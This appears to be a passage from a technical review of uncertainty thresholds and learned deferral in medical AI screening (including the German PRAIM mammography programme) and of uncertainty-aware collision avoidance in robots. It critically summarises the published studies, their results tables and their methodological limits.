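Christian Leibig, who led the first large retinal test, later applied thresholds to breast screening. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used 1.19 million mammography studies from eight German sites. The network gives each study a malignancy score between 0 and 1. Studies below a lower threshold count as normal, those above an upper threshold count as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. The team set the thresholds on data from six sites and tested them unchanged on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal studies from the other two.

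| Who decides, at the two new sites | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share correctly cleared by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Network alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, set to clear more studies | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The network was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, yet the combination was better than either alone. This is possible because the network was better than the radiologists on the studies it was confident about. The thresholds also transferred well, unlike the one in the thyroid study, which sent nearly everyone to a radiologist. The share of studies cleared was 60.7% at the original sites and 63.0% at the new ones. However, all eight sites belonged to the same national programme.

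The sensitivities can't be compared with the British ones because Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had detected. Two readers together therefore find 100% by definition, while the British data also include cancers that appeared later. The study can't show how the network would handle cancers that both readers missed. It also assumes that radiologists accept every confident answer, which only live use can test. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes one programme of live use. Vara, which employs several of the researchers, funded the study by Leibig and colleagues.

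The mammography methods are more alike than the terms "uncertainty threshold" and "learned deferral" suggest. Leibig and colleagues also used human records, choosing their thresholds by calculating the combined performance of the network and radiologists on past readings. CoDoC uses only a case's score, so it would treat the photographs with the reflection and those with the red dot identically. Both methods mainly set the scores at which a case goes to a human. Only a rule that also uses the image or the patient's details can learn that two cases with the same score differ in difficulty for clinicians.

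### Uncertainty as part of a learned rule

*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) combines the two approaches by adding the network's diagnostic uncertainty to a learned deferral rule. In detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the rule with uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the rule without it. Both reached an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.96, so the rule without uncertainty evidently sent clinicians many cases unnecessarily.

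Simple uncertainty rules can also work well with physicians' real readings. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested a network that looks for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on chest X-rays. When the network decided first and deferred to physicians if uncertain, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.7% for the network alone and 80.8% for physicians alone. When physicians decided first and deferred to the network, accuracy was 82.4%. The margins of error overlap, so the advantage over the network alone is tentative.

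Learned deferral depends on the clinician and the model being better at different cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found this difference in assessing liver scarring on CT scans, where radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the network was better at diagnosing early scarring. A decision model that combined them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

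### The case for thresholds

A hospital can use an uncertainty threshold from the first day because setting one requires only the costs of errors and referrals, not a record of human decisions. A learned rule needs enough human errors to show a pattern. If clinicians are right 95% of the time, 1,000 readings contain about 50 errors. If those readings are divided evenly among ten types of case, each type has 100, and a measured accuracy of 95% for one type would be uncertain by about 4 points either way. That estimate may be too imprecise to show whether the network or the clinician is better. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training a model on a small set of human answers and using it to fill in the rest, but that model's mistakes then affect the deferral rule.

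Thresholds are also easier to audit, because anyone can check a score against a published number and count the referrals. Testing the network and the human separately isn't enough to audit a learned rule. In an experiment on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated human moderator, but 0.45 when the separately trained models chose between the two.

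The strongest argument for uncertainty thresholds is that a learned rule can become outdated when the clinicians change. Suppose new clinicians join the clinic in the retinal example and have the opposite strengths, with 65% accuracy on the photographs with a reflection and 95% on those with a red dot. The old learned rule still refers the photographs with a reflection, so the clinic gets $65+80=145$ of the 200 photographs right. Either threshold, which ignores the clinicians' strengths, would still give 160.

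Changes in staff or workload also affect how well thresholds perform, even though a threshold can be computed without information about the clinicians. If overwork lowers the original clinicians' accuracy by 20 points on both kinds of case, the learned rule gives 155 correct answers, but the threshold that refers everything gives only 120.

### Evidence on learned rules under change

Madras and colleagues expect some learned deferral rules to carry over to new decision-makers, because people tend to share weaknesses, and they suggest collecting decisions from many people. Raghu and colleagues' retinal work supports this to a degree. Their disagreement scores, trained on ordinary grades, still worked on images with an agreed grade. The doctors grading those images tended to be specialists and agreed more often. But this tested only the prediction of human difficulty, not the accuracy of final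 decisions after deferral.

Mozannar and Sontag changed the images instead, training on complete chest X-rays and erasing a random rectangle that covered 10% to 66% of each test X-ray. As the rectangle grew, their method's lead over the alternatives shrank in AUC but stayed constant on a measure that gives more weight to the rarer class. The simulated radiologist's accuracy didn't change, so the test covers damage to the machine's input but not changes in the human.

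CoDoC's results at different hospitals are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. For the American collection, which had about 30 cancers in its test set, Dvijotham and colleagues refitted the rule on 7,074 local examinations, as many as they used for testing. This shows that the method can work at a new site with local data, but not that a rule fitted at one site will work at another. The liver system did undergo testing on two outside datasets, where its score on a measure similar to AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and 0.86, with some automatic adaptation to the new scans. More recent theory, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), addresses the problem of experts who vary.

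Any clinic that uses learned deferral will probably have to refit the deferral rule, but normal operation doesn't supply the data needed to do so. Clinicians read only the referred cases, so their accuracy on the others gradually becomes unknown. To keep the rule current, the clinic would have to give clinicians a random sample of the cases that weren't referred, without showing them the network's answer.

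## What happens when clinicians receive the referred cases

Simulations of referral, including the tests of CoDoC, use clinicians' stored answers and assume that the clinicians would have given the same answers if the software had referred the cases to them. But those clinicians worked without the software. A clinician who knows that the software was uncertain about a case may examine it more carefully, or may infer something about the case from the referral itself. Either reaction would change clinicians' accuracy on referred cases, and therefore the accuracy of the whole system.

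### Telling people that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An ensemble of networks scored each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal, and the system deferred photographs whose scores fell within a fixed range. This rule used the ensemble's ordinary confidence, not the disagreement among its members. The researchers recruited 198 people online, who each judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. The last two accuracies in the table are calculated from averages in the paper.

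| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56.5% |
| The notice and the prediction | About 59% |

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, but they didn't record how long anyone took.

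Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall, partly because the researchers had chosen photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while seeing a correct one raised it by only 5.1 points, since participants already tended to agree with the model when it was right. A system that refers a case should therefore probably hide its prediction at least until the human has given an answer.

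The photographs that the model misclassified were also harder for people. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. On a more ordinary mix of photographs, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time. Referral doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups of people differed and the 80 photographs were unusually hard even for deferred ones. Still, these results are one more reason not to assume that clinicians will be as accurate on referred cases as they are on average.

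*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three conditions, which could occur in any combination: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the AI's predictions or a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

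The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that a deferral didn't indicate whether the disease was present. They may also have thought more readily of the diseases for which the AI showed a prediction.

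The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives good evidence that deferral failed to prevent missed treatments, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that it increased them. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, but the patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the rise. The randomised comparison was between the two groups with AI, and their rates of missed treatment were practically the same.

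The researchers used the true diagnoses, not an uncertainty score, to decide which predictions to hide. They hid the wrong predictions, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the hidden set. A real uncertainty score would hide many more correct predictions and leave some wrong ones visible.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience might protect against missed treatments, though the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. The wildlife experiment more closely resembles screening programmes that refer the whole case, because Jabbour and colleagues hid some predictions about a patient while showing others.

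### Showing clinicians the uncertainty

Software can also show its uncertainty and let the clinician decide what to do with it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with five networks that outlined infected tissue on MRI scans. Thirty Monte Carlo dropout passes through each network produced a heat map of predictive entropy. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 outlines, half of them with the map. With the map, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds.

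A useful map should raise trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones. Duan and colleagues chose ten outlines each of high, medium and low quality, but they report trust only as an average over all of them. They also did not measure whether physicians found more errors. The map marked the area that was wrong in four of five obvious failures, but it could have given false reassurance in the fifth. Trust rose most among the three residents, who may also be the least likely to notice an error that the map doesn't mark.

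In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) recorded the changes clinicians made. Four oncologists corrected automatic outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again with a map of the disagreement among ten networks. The networks formed a deep ensemble, except that each was trained on a slightly different part of the data. Three of the oncologists were 14% to 33% faster the second time, while the fourth only estimated the time taken.

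In the areas of lowest uncertainty, the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels when they had the map. Rogowski and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the networks. If the edits the oncologists skipped were matters of taste, they saved time without harming patients, but if those edits would have fixed real errors, the map made the outlines worse. The networks' outlines already closely matched the corrected ones, with mean Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99, so there was little error to miss. The oncologists warned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured area. They always edited without the map first, so practice may also explain some of the time saved and some of the drop in edits.

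A numerical score doesn't prevent overreliance either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a network's prediction and its uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of these wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so their scores were misleading. The study had no comparison group that saw predictions without scores, so it can't show whether the scores reduced agreement with wrong predictions.

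*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested the reverse of referral by replacing radiologists' opinions with the AI's in uncertain cases. The radiologists' AUC (out of 100) was 83.0 unaided, 84.0 when they saw the AI's interpretation and 84.3 with the replacement. The AI alone reached 85.9. These differences are small, but they suggest that the human isn't always the better judge of an uncertain case.

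### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

In live use, referred patients often have to wait or travel, which stored images can't show. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy. The fieldwork lasted eight months in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

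The system could reject a photograph as ungradable based on its image quality, not on a Bayesian score or a measure of doubt between diagnoses. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that poor lighting led to ungradable photographs and frustrated users. Bad network connections delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule appointments. The researchers also raised concerns about the time, money and travel the process could require of patients.

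Passing an ungradable photograph to a specialist may not help, so the nurse has to retake it under better conditions or explain to the patient why there is no result. The study relied on observation and interviews, so it identifies these problems but doesn't measure how many patients went without a diagnosis because of them.

### Mammograms marked normal in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. As in the 2022 mammography analysis, the software compared an ordinary confidence score for cancer with two thresholds, without sampling weights.

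1. If the score was low enough, the software tagged the examination "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. This happened for 56.7% of examinations.
2. If the score was very high and the radiologist had nevertheless called the examination unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and asked for a second look.
3. All other examinations appeared without a label.

Two radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two submitted the report through the AI-supported viewer. In the table, a recall means that a woman had to come back for further tests.

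| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group (margin 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. The recall result depends on the adjustment, since the raw recall rate was clearly higher in the AI group. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose the viewer for each examination and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest.

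The researchers therefore gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by the pair of readers and the presence of a "normal" tag. The result barely changed when they also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round. In a placebo analysis, where there should have been no effect, the difference was 0.8%, with a margin of about 11 points either way. This makes a large bias unlikely, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

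Most of the gain probably came from the alerts, not from leaving uncertain cases to humans. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The second radiologist could have caught some of these cancers, so the paper's claim that they would otherwise have been missed may be too strong. Radiologists read the unlabelled examinations as they always had, so PRAIM provides little evidence about whether the software picked the right cases to leave to them.

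More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and doesn't always become dangerous. Longer follow-up is needed to determine how many of the women benefited.

### Less attention to cases marked normal

A "normal" tag could make radiologists careless, and PRAIM contains some evidence on this. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classified as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among the 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, but they found 20.

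This could mean that the tag led them to overlook about 16 cancers. However, they sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference in both groups, which doesn't look like inattention. The cancer counts are also small enough for chance to matter, and radiologists may have picked easier examinations for the AI viewer. Even 16 misses would be far fewer than the 204 cancers found after alerts. The true number of misses could be higher, because neither group's count includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists overlooked.

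Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. The tag's effect on speed is unknown, because clear mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

### Workload, delay and a harder caseload

PRAIM also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would be 15.0% lower, and workload, measured by the number of examinations, would be 56.7% lower. In the AI group, the mean reading time was 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 seconds for the others, so the tagged examinations made up 59% of the total but only about 46% of the reading time.

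Radiologists would also be reading a different mix of examinations. They found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women overall, but in 14.2 of every 1,000 whose examinations had no "normal" tag, so those who read only the untagged examinations would see cancer more than twice as often. That might keep them alert, since it is hard to watch for something that almost never appears. But the remaining healthy women's mammograms would look more suspicious than average, and radiologists would lose the easy examinations that break up the day. The calculation assumes that they would read the untagged examinations as they did in the full mix, which PRAIM can't test because its radiologists still read everything.

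How long referred patients wait depends on whether specialists can keep up. Suppose a clinic sees 50 patients a day and a specialist has time for 12 referrals. At a referral rate of 20%, the specialist can see all 10 patients referred each day. If a new camera raises the rate to 40%, the backlog grows by 8 patients a day. After four working weeks, 160 patients are waiting, and a new patient waits about 13 working days. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on a retinal screening study, lists better attendance at follow-up appointments among the advantages of getting a result on the spot. Patients the software refers don't get that benefit because they have to wait for a specialist's result.

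*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live trial in which Google's mammography system ran on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites without influencing anyone's care. The researchers also had to recalibrate the threshold here because the data had shifted. A silent trial like this can reveal an unworkable referral rate before patients have to wait, but it can't show how clinicians would respond to the referrals.

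### Bayesian scores in clinical use

Neither the Thai nor the German system sampled weights to decide whom to refer. For dropout, the closest evidence on clinicians' behaviour comes from the spinal tuberculosis experiment, which used stored scans and didn't affect any patient's treatment. *MamNet-PT*, a 2026 study of brain tumour outlines, describes its dropout map as a research output, not as validated support for clinical decisions. It didn't test whether the map helps anyone read a scan.

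These studies can't rule out that an approved product already refers patients by dropout or variational uncertainty, but none of them shows that such referral improves care. Some physicians would evidently welcome software that reports its uncertainty. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study, a radiologist complained that the software always provides an answer and never indicates uncertainty.

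## Robots that slow down or steer away when uncertain

A clinic can keep an unclear scan until a specialist has time, but a moving robot has to act within a fraction of a second, often with nobody around to take over. It also has options besides answering or referring, such as slowing down slightly, passing an obstacle at a greater distance, or switching to a simpler, more careful program. Researchers have mostly either added a penalty for uncertainty when scoring possible movements or set a threshold above which the robot stops following its usual controller.

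### A collision cost that depends on speed

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, worked on robots that learn by trial and error. Such a robot has to hit things to learn what leads to a collision, so they tried to keep those collisions slow. Their network takes a camera image and a planned series of movements, and returns a raw score $f$ for a collision within the next one to two seconds. The cautious estimate of the collision probability is

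$$\tilde P=\sigma\big(\mathbb E[f]+\lambda\,\mathrm{SD}[f]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the mean and standard deviation are taken over sampled networks, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The collision cost is $\tilde P$ times the squared speed, times a constant. Squared speed is proportional to the energy of an impact, so a crash at half the speed costs a quarter as much. The planner adds the cost of missing the target speed, picks the cheapest of a fixed set of movements, carries out its first step and then plans again.

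Suppose the mean score is −2 and $\lambda=1$. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the cautious estimate is 0.14, close to the 0.12 given by the mean alone. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.50. To keep the collision cost the same in both cases, the robot would have to reduce its speed by about 47%, since $\sqrt{0.14/0.50}\approx0.53$. The planner also penalizes low speed, so the actual reduction depends on how the two terms are weighted.

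Kahn and colleagues measure the spread of the raw scores because the spread is hard to see in probabilities near 0 or 1. If the scores have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, most sampled probabilities lie between 0.0003 and 0.02, so the samples appear to agree. But adding one standard deviation to the mean score gives a cautious estimate of 0.018, about seven times the 0.0025 from the mean alone.

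A referral threshold only requires uncertainty scores to be in the right order. A robot's speed also depends on their size, so doubling every standard deviation changes how fast it moves. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends strongly on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash at speed, and if they are too high, it will always be too cautious to do its job well.

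They sampled by combining dropout with bootstrapping, which trains several networks on different random resamples of the robot's experience. They used 50 networks in simulation but had to use only 5 on real robots to keep the computation fast enough. If the spread came only from differences between networks, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 10% with 50 networks and 35% with 5. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, the cautious estimate from five networks could easily fall anywhere between 0.33 and 0.67.

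### A quadrotor and a model car

In the first test, a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s. When it ignored uncertainty, it flew close to the target speed but had fast collisions during training. Raising $\lambda$ made the collisions slower but also slowed learning, and with large values the quadrotor never performed as well as the less cautious versions.

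Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant to test whether any penalty would make a robot safer simply by slowing it down. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make training safer and made the quadrotor worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the quadrotor performed its task far worse. This is good evidence that the uncertainty term responded to the surroundings.

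The results with constants also suggest how overconfident the networks were. Adding 10 to a raw score of −2 gives a collision probability of 99.97%, which should have slowed the quadrotor sharply. Since adding 10 didn't help, many raw scores were probably below −10. That would explain why, in the paper's appendix, raising the collision penalty without accounting for uncertainty did not reduce crashes. The planner multiplies the penalty by the collision probability, so even a much larger penalty has little effect when that probability is near zero.

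The real quadrotor, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 m/s. Over five repetitions, the version with $\lambda=2$ had far fewer collisions than the one that didn't account for uncertainty, especially at higher speeds. But it took longer to approach the target speed and was still slower at the end. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it had settled on a mediocre strategy because it explored too little, or that its uncertainty estimates were too high. A human pilot intervened whenever a crash seemed imminent, and each intervention counted as a collision, so the collision counts depend partly on the pilot's judgement.

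The model car had real collisions during training, which switches on its front recorded. With $\lambda=1$, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than the version that ignored uncertainty, at similar driving speeds. This is weak evidence because each version had only two runs. If the version that ignored uncertainty had 100 such crashes, a drop to 87 would be about as large as chance typically produces. After training, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision, so any benefit was limited to fewer high-speed crashes during training.

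### Steering away instead of braking

Slowing down is the wrong response on a motorway, or when someone is moving towards the robot. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore removed speed from the uncertainty term and applied the penalty to directions of travel. Their simulated robot compares 11 headings at each step and takes the one with the lowest value of

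$$200\,\mathrm{Var}[P]+25\,\mathbb E[P]+2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

where $P$ is the predicted collision probability and $t_{\text{goal}}$ the estimated time to the goal. Suppose two headings both have an average collision probability of 0.1, but the sampled predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. The difference in variance adds 16 to the cost of the more uncertain heading. The robot would accept 8 more units of travel time to avoid it.

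The predictions come from five bootstrapped networks with 20 dropout passes each. All 100 passes took 32 milliseconds on a small cloud computer without a graphics processor, which is fast enough for a robot at walking speed. The networks were tiny and received positions and velocities instead of images. For larger models, *ELLIPSE* (2026) calls the delay from multiple passes prohibitive in real-time robotics and uses a single-pass method.

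Lütjens and colleagues addressed the exploration problem by making the weight on variance strongly negative early in training, so that the robot sought out uncertain movements, and then raising it steadily to 200. In a hard task with an obstacle close to the start, a robot with a constant variance penalty got stuck with collisions in 80% of runs, while the robot with the rising penalty found a better strategy.

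The robot was trained with one simulated pedestrian who cooperated in avoiding collisions, and its observations were then altered. The table shows the variance summed over the 11 headings.

| Observations in the test | Total variance | Collisions compared with a robot that ignores uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
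| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Collisions fell in three of the four altered tests, but larger increases in variance did not reliably bring larger reductions. Missing observations raised the variance more than noise did, yet collisions stayed about the same. When the pedestrian's position was hidden, the total variance across the 11 headings was 2.41. The maximum is about 2.75, because the variance of a probability can't be much above 0.25. The sampled networks were therefore split almost evenly between "collision" and "no collision" for nearly every heading. That leaves little difference between headings, although with a weight of 200 a small difference can still determine which one the robot chooses.

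The result was worse in the most important test for safety. The robot's uncertainty did not rise significantly when it met uncooperative pedestrians, which are the paper's opening example of a novel danger. Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have already learned to handle pedestrians who walk in a straight line, since cooperative ones also do this while they are far away. Or dropout may have produced overconfident estimates, as other researchers had found. Collision rates would help to decide between the two, since a robot that handles uncooperative pedestrians well should not hit them more often than cooperative ones.

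The choice of score may also have contributed. Lütjens and colleagues used the variance of the probabilities, which Kahn and colleagues had avoided because it shrinks when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. A more basic problem is that the network receives only positions and velocities, and a pedestrian who will not give way can have the same position and velocity as one who is about to step aside.

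### A walking robot on unfamiliar ground

The most relevant recent hardware trial used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026) trained networks in simulation to predict where the robot's feet would land, given the height of the ground ahead and the commanded velocity. Velocity matters because the robot may stumble at a faster pace on ground it can cross safely at a slow walk.

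Three networks with 20 dropout passes each give 60 predictions per step. The variance of these predictions sets a penalty that is highest at each predicted foothold and fades with distance, and the planner looks for a path with a low total penalty. An extra training term encourages higher uncertainty where predictions are worse, so the uncertainty estimate is not a plain dropout score. Singh and colleagues trained the networks only on flat ground at constant speeds, then used them on the real robot without retraining.

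In simulation, with ten planning runs for each kind of cost map on mixed terrain, the uncertainty map reduced the mean "feasibility error" by 37%. This error is the difference between the stability calculated from predicted footholds and the stability calculated from actual ones. It doesn't count slips or falls. A robot that stays on ground similar to its training terrain will predict its footholds well, so the measure favours the behaviour that the uncertainty cost encourages. The result is still useful because it shows that the planner found paths over such ground.

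Singh and colleagues tested the real robot on two raised platforms and a ramp, with three starting points each, and compared foothold errors in the stretches flagged as most uncertain with errors in the rest of the walk. If uncertainty identifies difficult footholds, the flagged stretches should have larger errors. They did in all nine simulated runs, but in only three of the nine real runs. In the other real runs, errors in the flagged stretches were equal in two and smaller in four. A simple measure of terrain roughness succeeded in only one of nine, so the claim that uncertainty beats roughness holds up. The claim that uncertainty marks difficult footholds on real ground has little support so far. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers set the number of flagged stretches to the known number of terrain changes.

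Ground can be unfamiliar without being hard to cross, much as an image from a new scanner can be easy to classify. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) keeps difficulty and unfamiliarity in separate map layers, so an operator can change the penalty for uncertainty without retraining the network. It also describes two off-road systems that use uncertainty in planning. EVORA combines uncertainty about the ground's grip with a measure of how unfamiliar the terrain is. *SALON* (2024) adjusts both path and speed, and its developers tested it on several robots. They assume that a ride gets rougher with speed, but acknowledge that this may not hold for some vehicles.

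Researchers judge these systems by how often a human has to intervene and how fast the robot drives, but slower robots usually need fewer interventions. As Kahn and colleagues' constant penalty shows, a robot can look safe just by doing its task badly.

### Switching to a cautious controller

Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a simulated robot follow its learned behaviour around people until it became uncertain. The controller proposes a speed and a change of heading, and 20 dropout passes show how much these proposals vary. The robot switches to ORCA, a geometric rule for avoiding collisions, when it is near a person, is not yet moving away, and either this variation or the variation in the network's internal features exceeds a threshold. It then treats every person as 1.5 times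 their actual size. Like Lütjens and colleagues, the researchers preferred this to braking because stopping isn't always safe when people move fast.

The table shows the share of collisions that the switch prevented. They compared dropout with an ensemble of 20 networks.

| Disturbance in the simulation | Prevented with dropout | Prevented with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the robot's observations | 100% | 79% |
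| Noise in the robot's movements | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

The failure with noisy movements probably comes from the robot rather than the score, because a robot that doesn't move as commanded won't carry out an evasive command accurately either. The good results may overstate performance, because Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after studying how uncertainty changed under these same disturbances. The simulated people also move according to a model based on ORCA, so the fallback may suit them better than it would suit real pedestrians.

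Dropout's lead over the ensemble is surprising, since ensembles did at least as well in many of the medical comparisons. One reason may be that Flögel and colleagues could adjust the dropout rate, a setting with no equivalent in an ensemble. They trained with a rate of 0.1 but raised it to 0.5 to measure uncertainty, and found that the right rate was crucial.

They compared the switch with never switching. A better comparison would be a robot that switched whenever a person came close, which would show how many of these collisions a simple distance rule could prevent. The ensemble's lower figures suggest that the uncertainty score matters, since both versions used the same distance rule, but they can't show whether a robot needs one at all to decide when to be careful.

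### The choice of score and the choice of threshold

Gaus and colleagues tested whether a Bayesian score changes what a robot does. They used three collections of recorded human activities, which a robot might have to recognise before helping someone. They compared seven scores for deciding when the robot should defer to a fallback, and set the thresholds so that the robot would act equally often with each score. The table gives the results for EGO4D, a collection of video from head-mounted cameras. The network was right 63.5% of the time on this collection.

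| Score | AUC for finding errors | Same decision as softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.666 | – |
| Three other softmax scores | 0.666 | 97.8–97.9% |
| Entropy over 30 dropout passes | 0.647 | 98.1% |
| Variance over 30 dropout passes | 0.660 | 99.2% |
| Entropy of a three-network ensemble | 0.673 | 99.5% |

Two unrelated rules that each act on 90% of cases would agree on 82% of them by chance. Agreement of 98% is well above that, and changing the score affects only about 40 of the 1,875 test recordings. For this kind of decision, 30 dropout passes seem to waste computation.

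The threshold affected accuracy much more than the choice of softmax score did. When the robot acted on every prediction, 36.5% of its actions were wrong, and acting on only the most confident tenth cut that rate by almost half. Replacing one softmax score with another changed accuracy by less than half a point. This comparison somewhat favors the threshold, because going from all cases to a tenth of them is a drastic change, while the seven scores all rank errors about equally badly. Still, the results suggest that developers should spend more time on the threshold than on the sampling method.

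Gaus and colleagues then tested whether this carried over to a robot's movements, using a simulation in which the robot had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage. The collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% as they loosened the threshold for acting. Some of this rise would occur even with random deferral, because a robot that acts more often has more chances to collide. When the robot acted equally often, four scores for deciding when to act gave nearly the same collision rate.

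The simulation is highly stylised and involved no physical robot. The researchers mapped seven activities to three movements by numbering the activities, dividing each number by three and using the remainder. Confusing activity 0 with activity 1 therefore causes a collision, but confusing 0 with 3 doesn't, because 0 and 3 both mean "left". The researchers present the simulation as a check on the consequences of acting or deferring, not as a model of navigation. Costs and collisions rose substantially when the robot's fallback was to drive straight ahead instead of waiting safely.

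Uncertainty scores are also useful only when the network is reasonably accurate. Gaus and colleagues trained on smaller shares of the data and found that scores ranked errors reliably only above about 33% accuracy on one collection, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on the third. Even above these thresholds, deferral may not help much. The network for the first collection reached 46% accuracy, but deferral hardly reduced its errors when the researchers removed half the frames.

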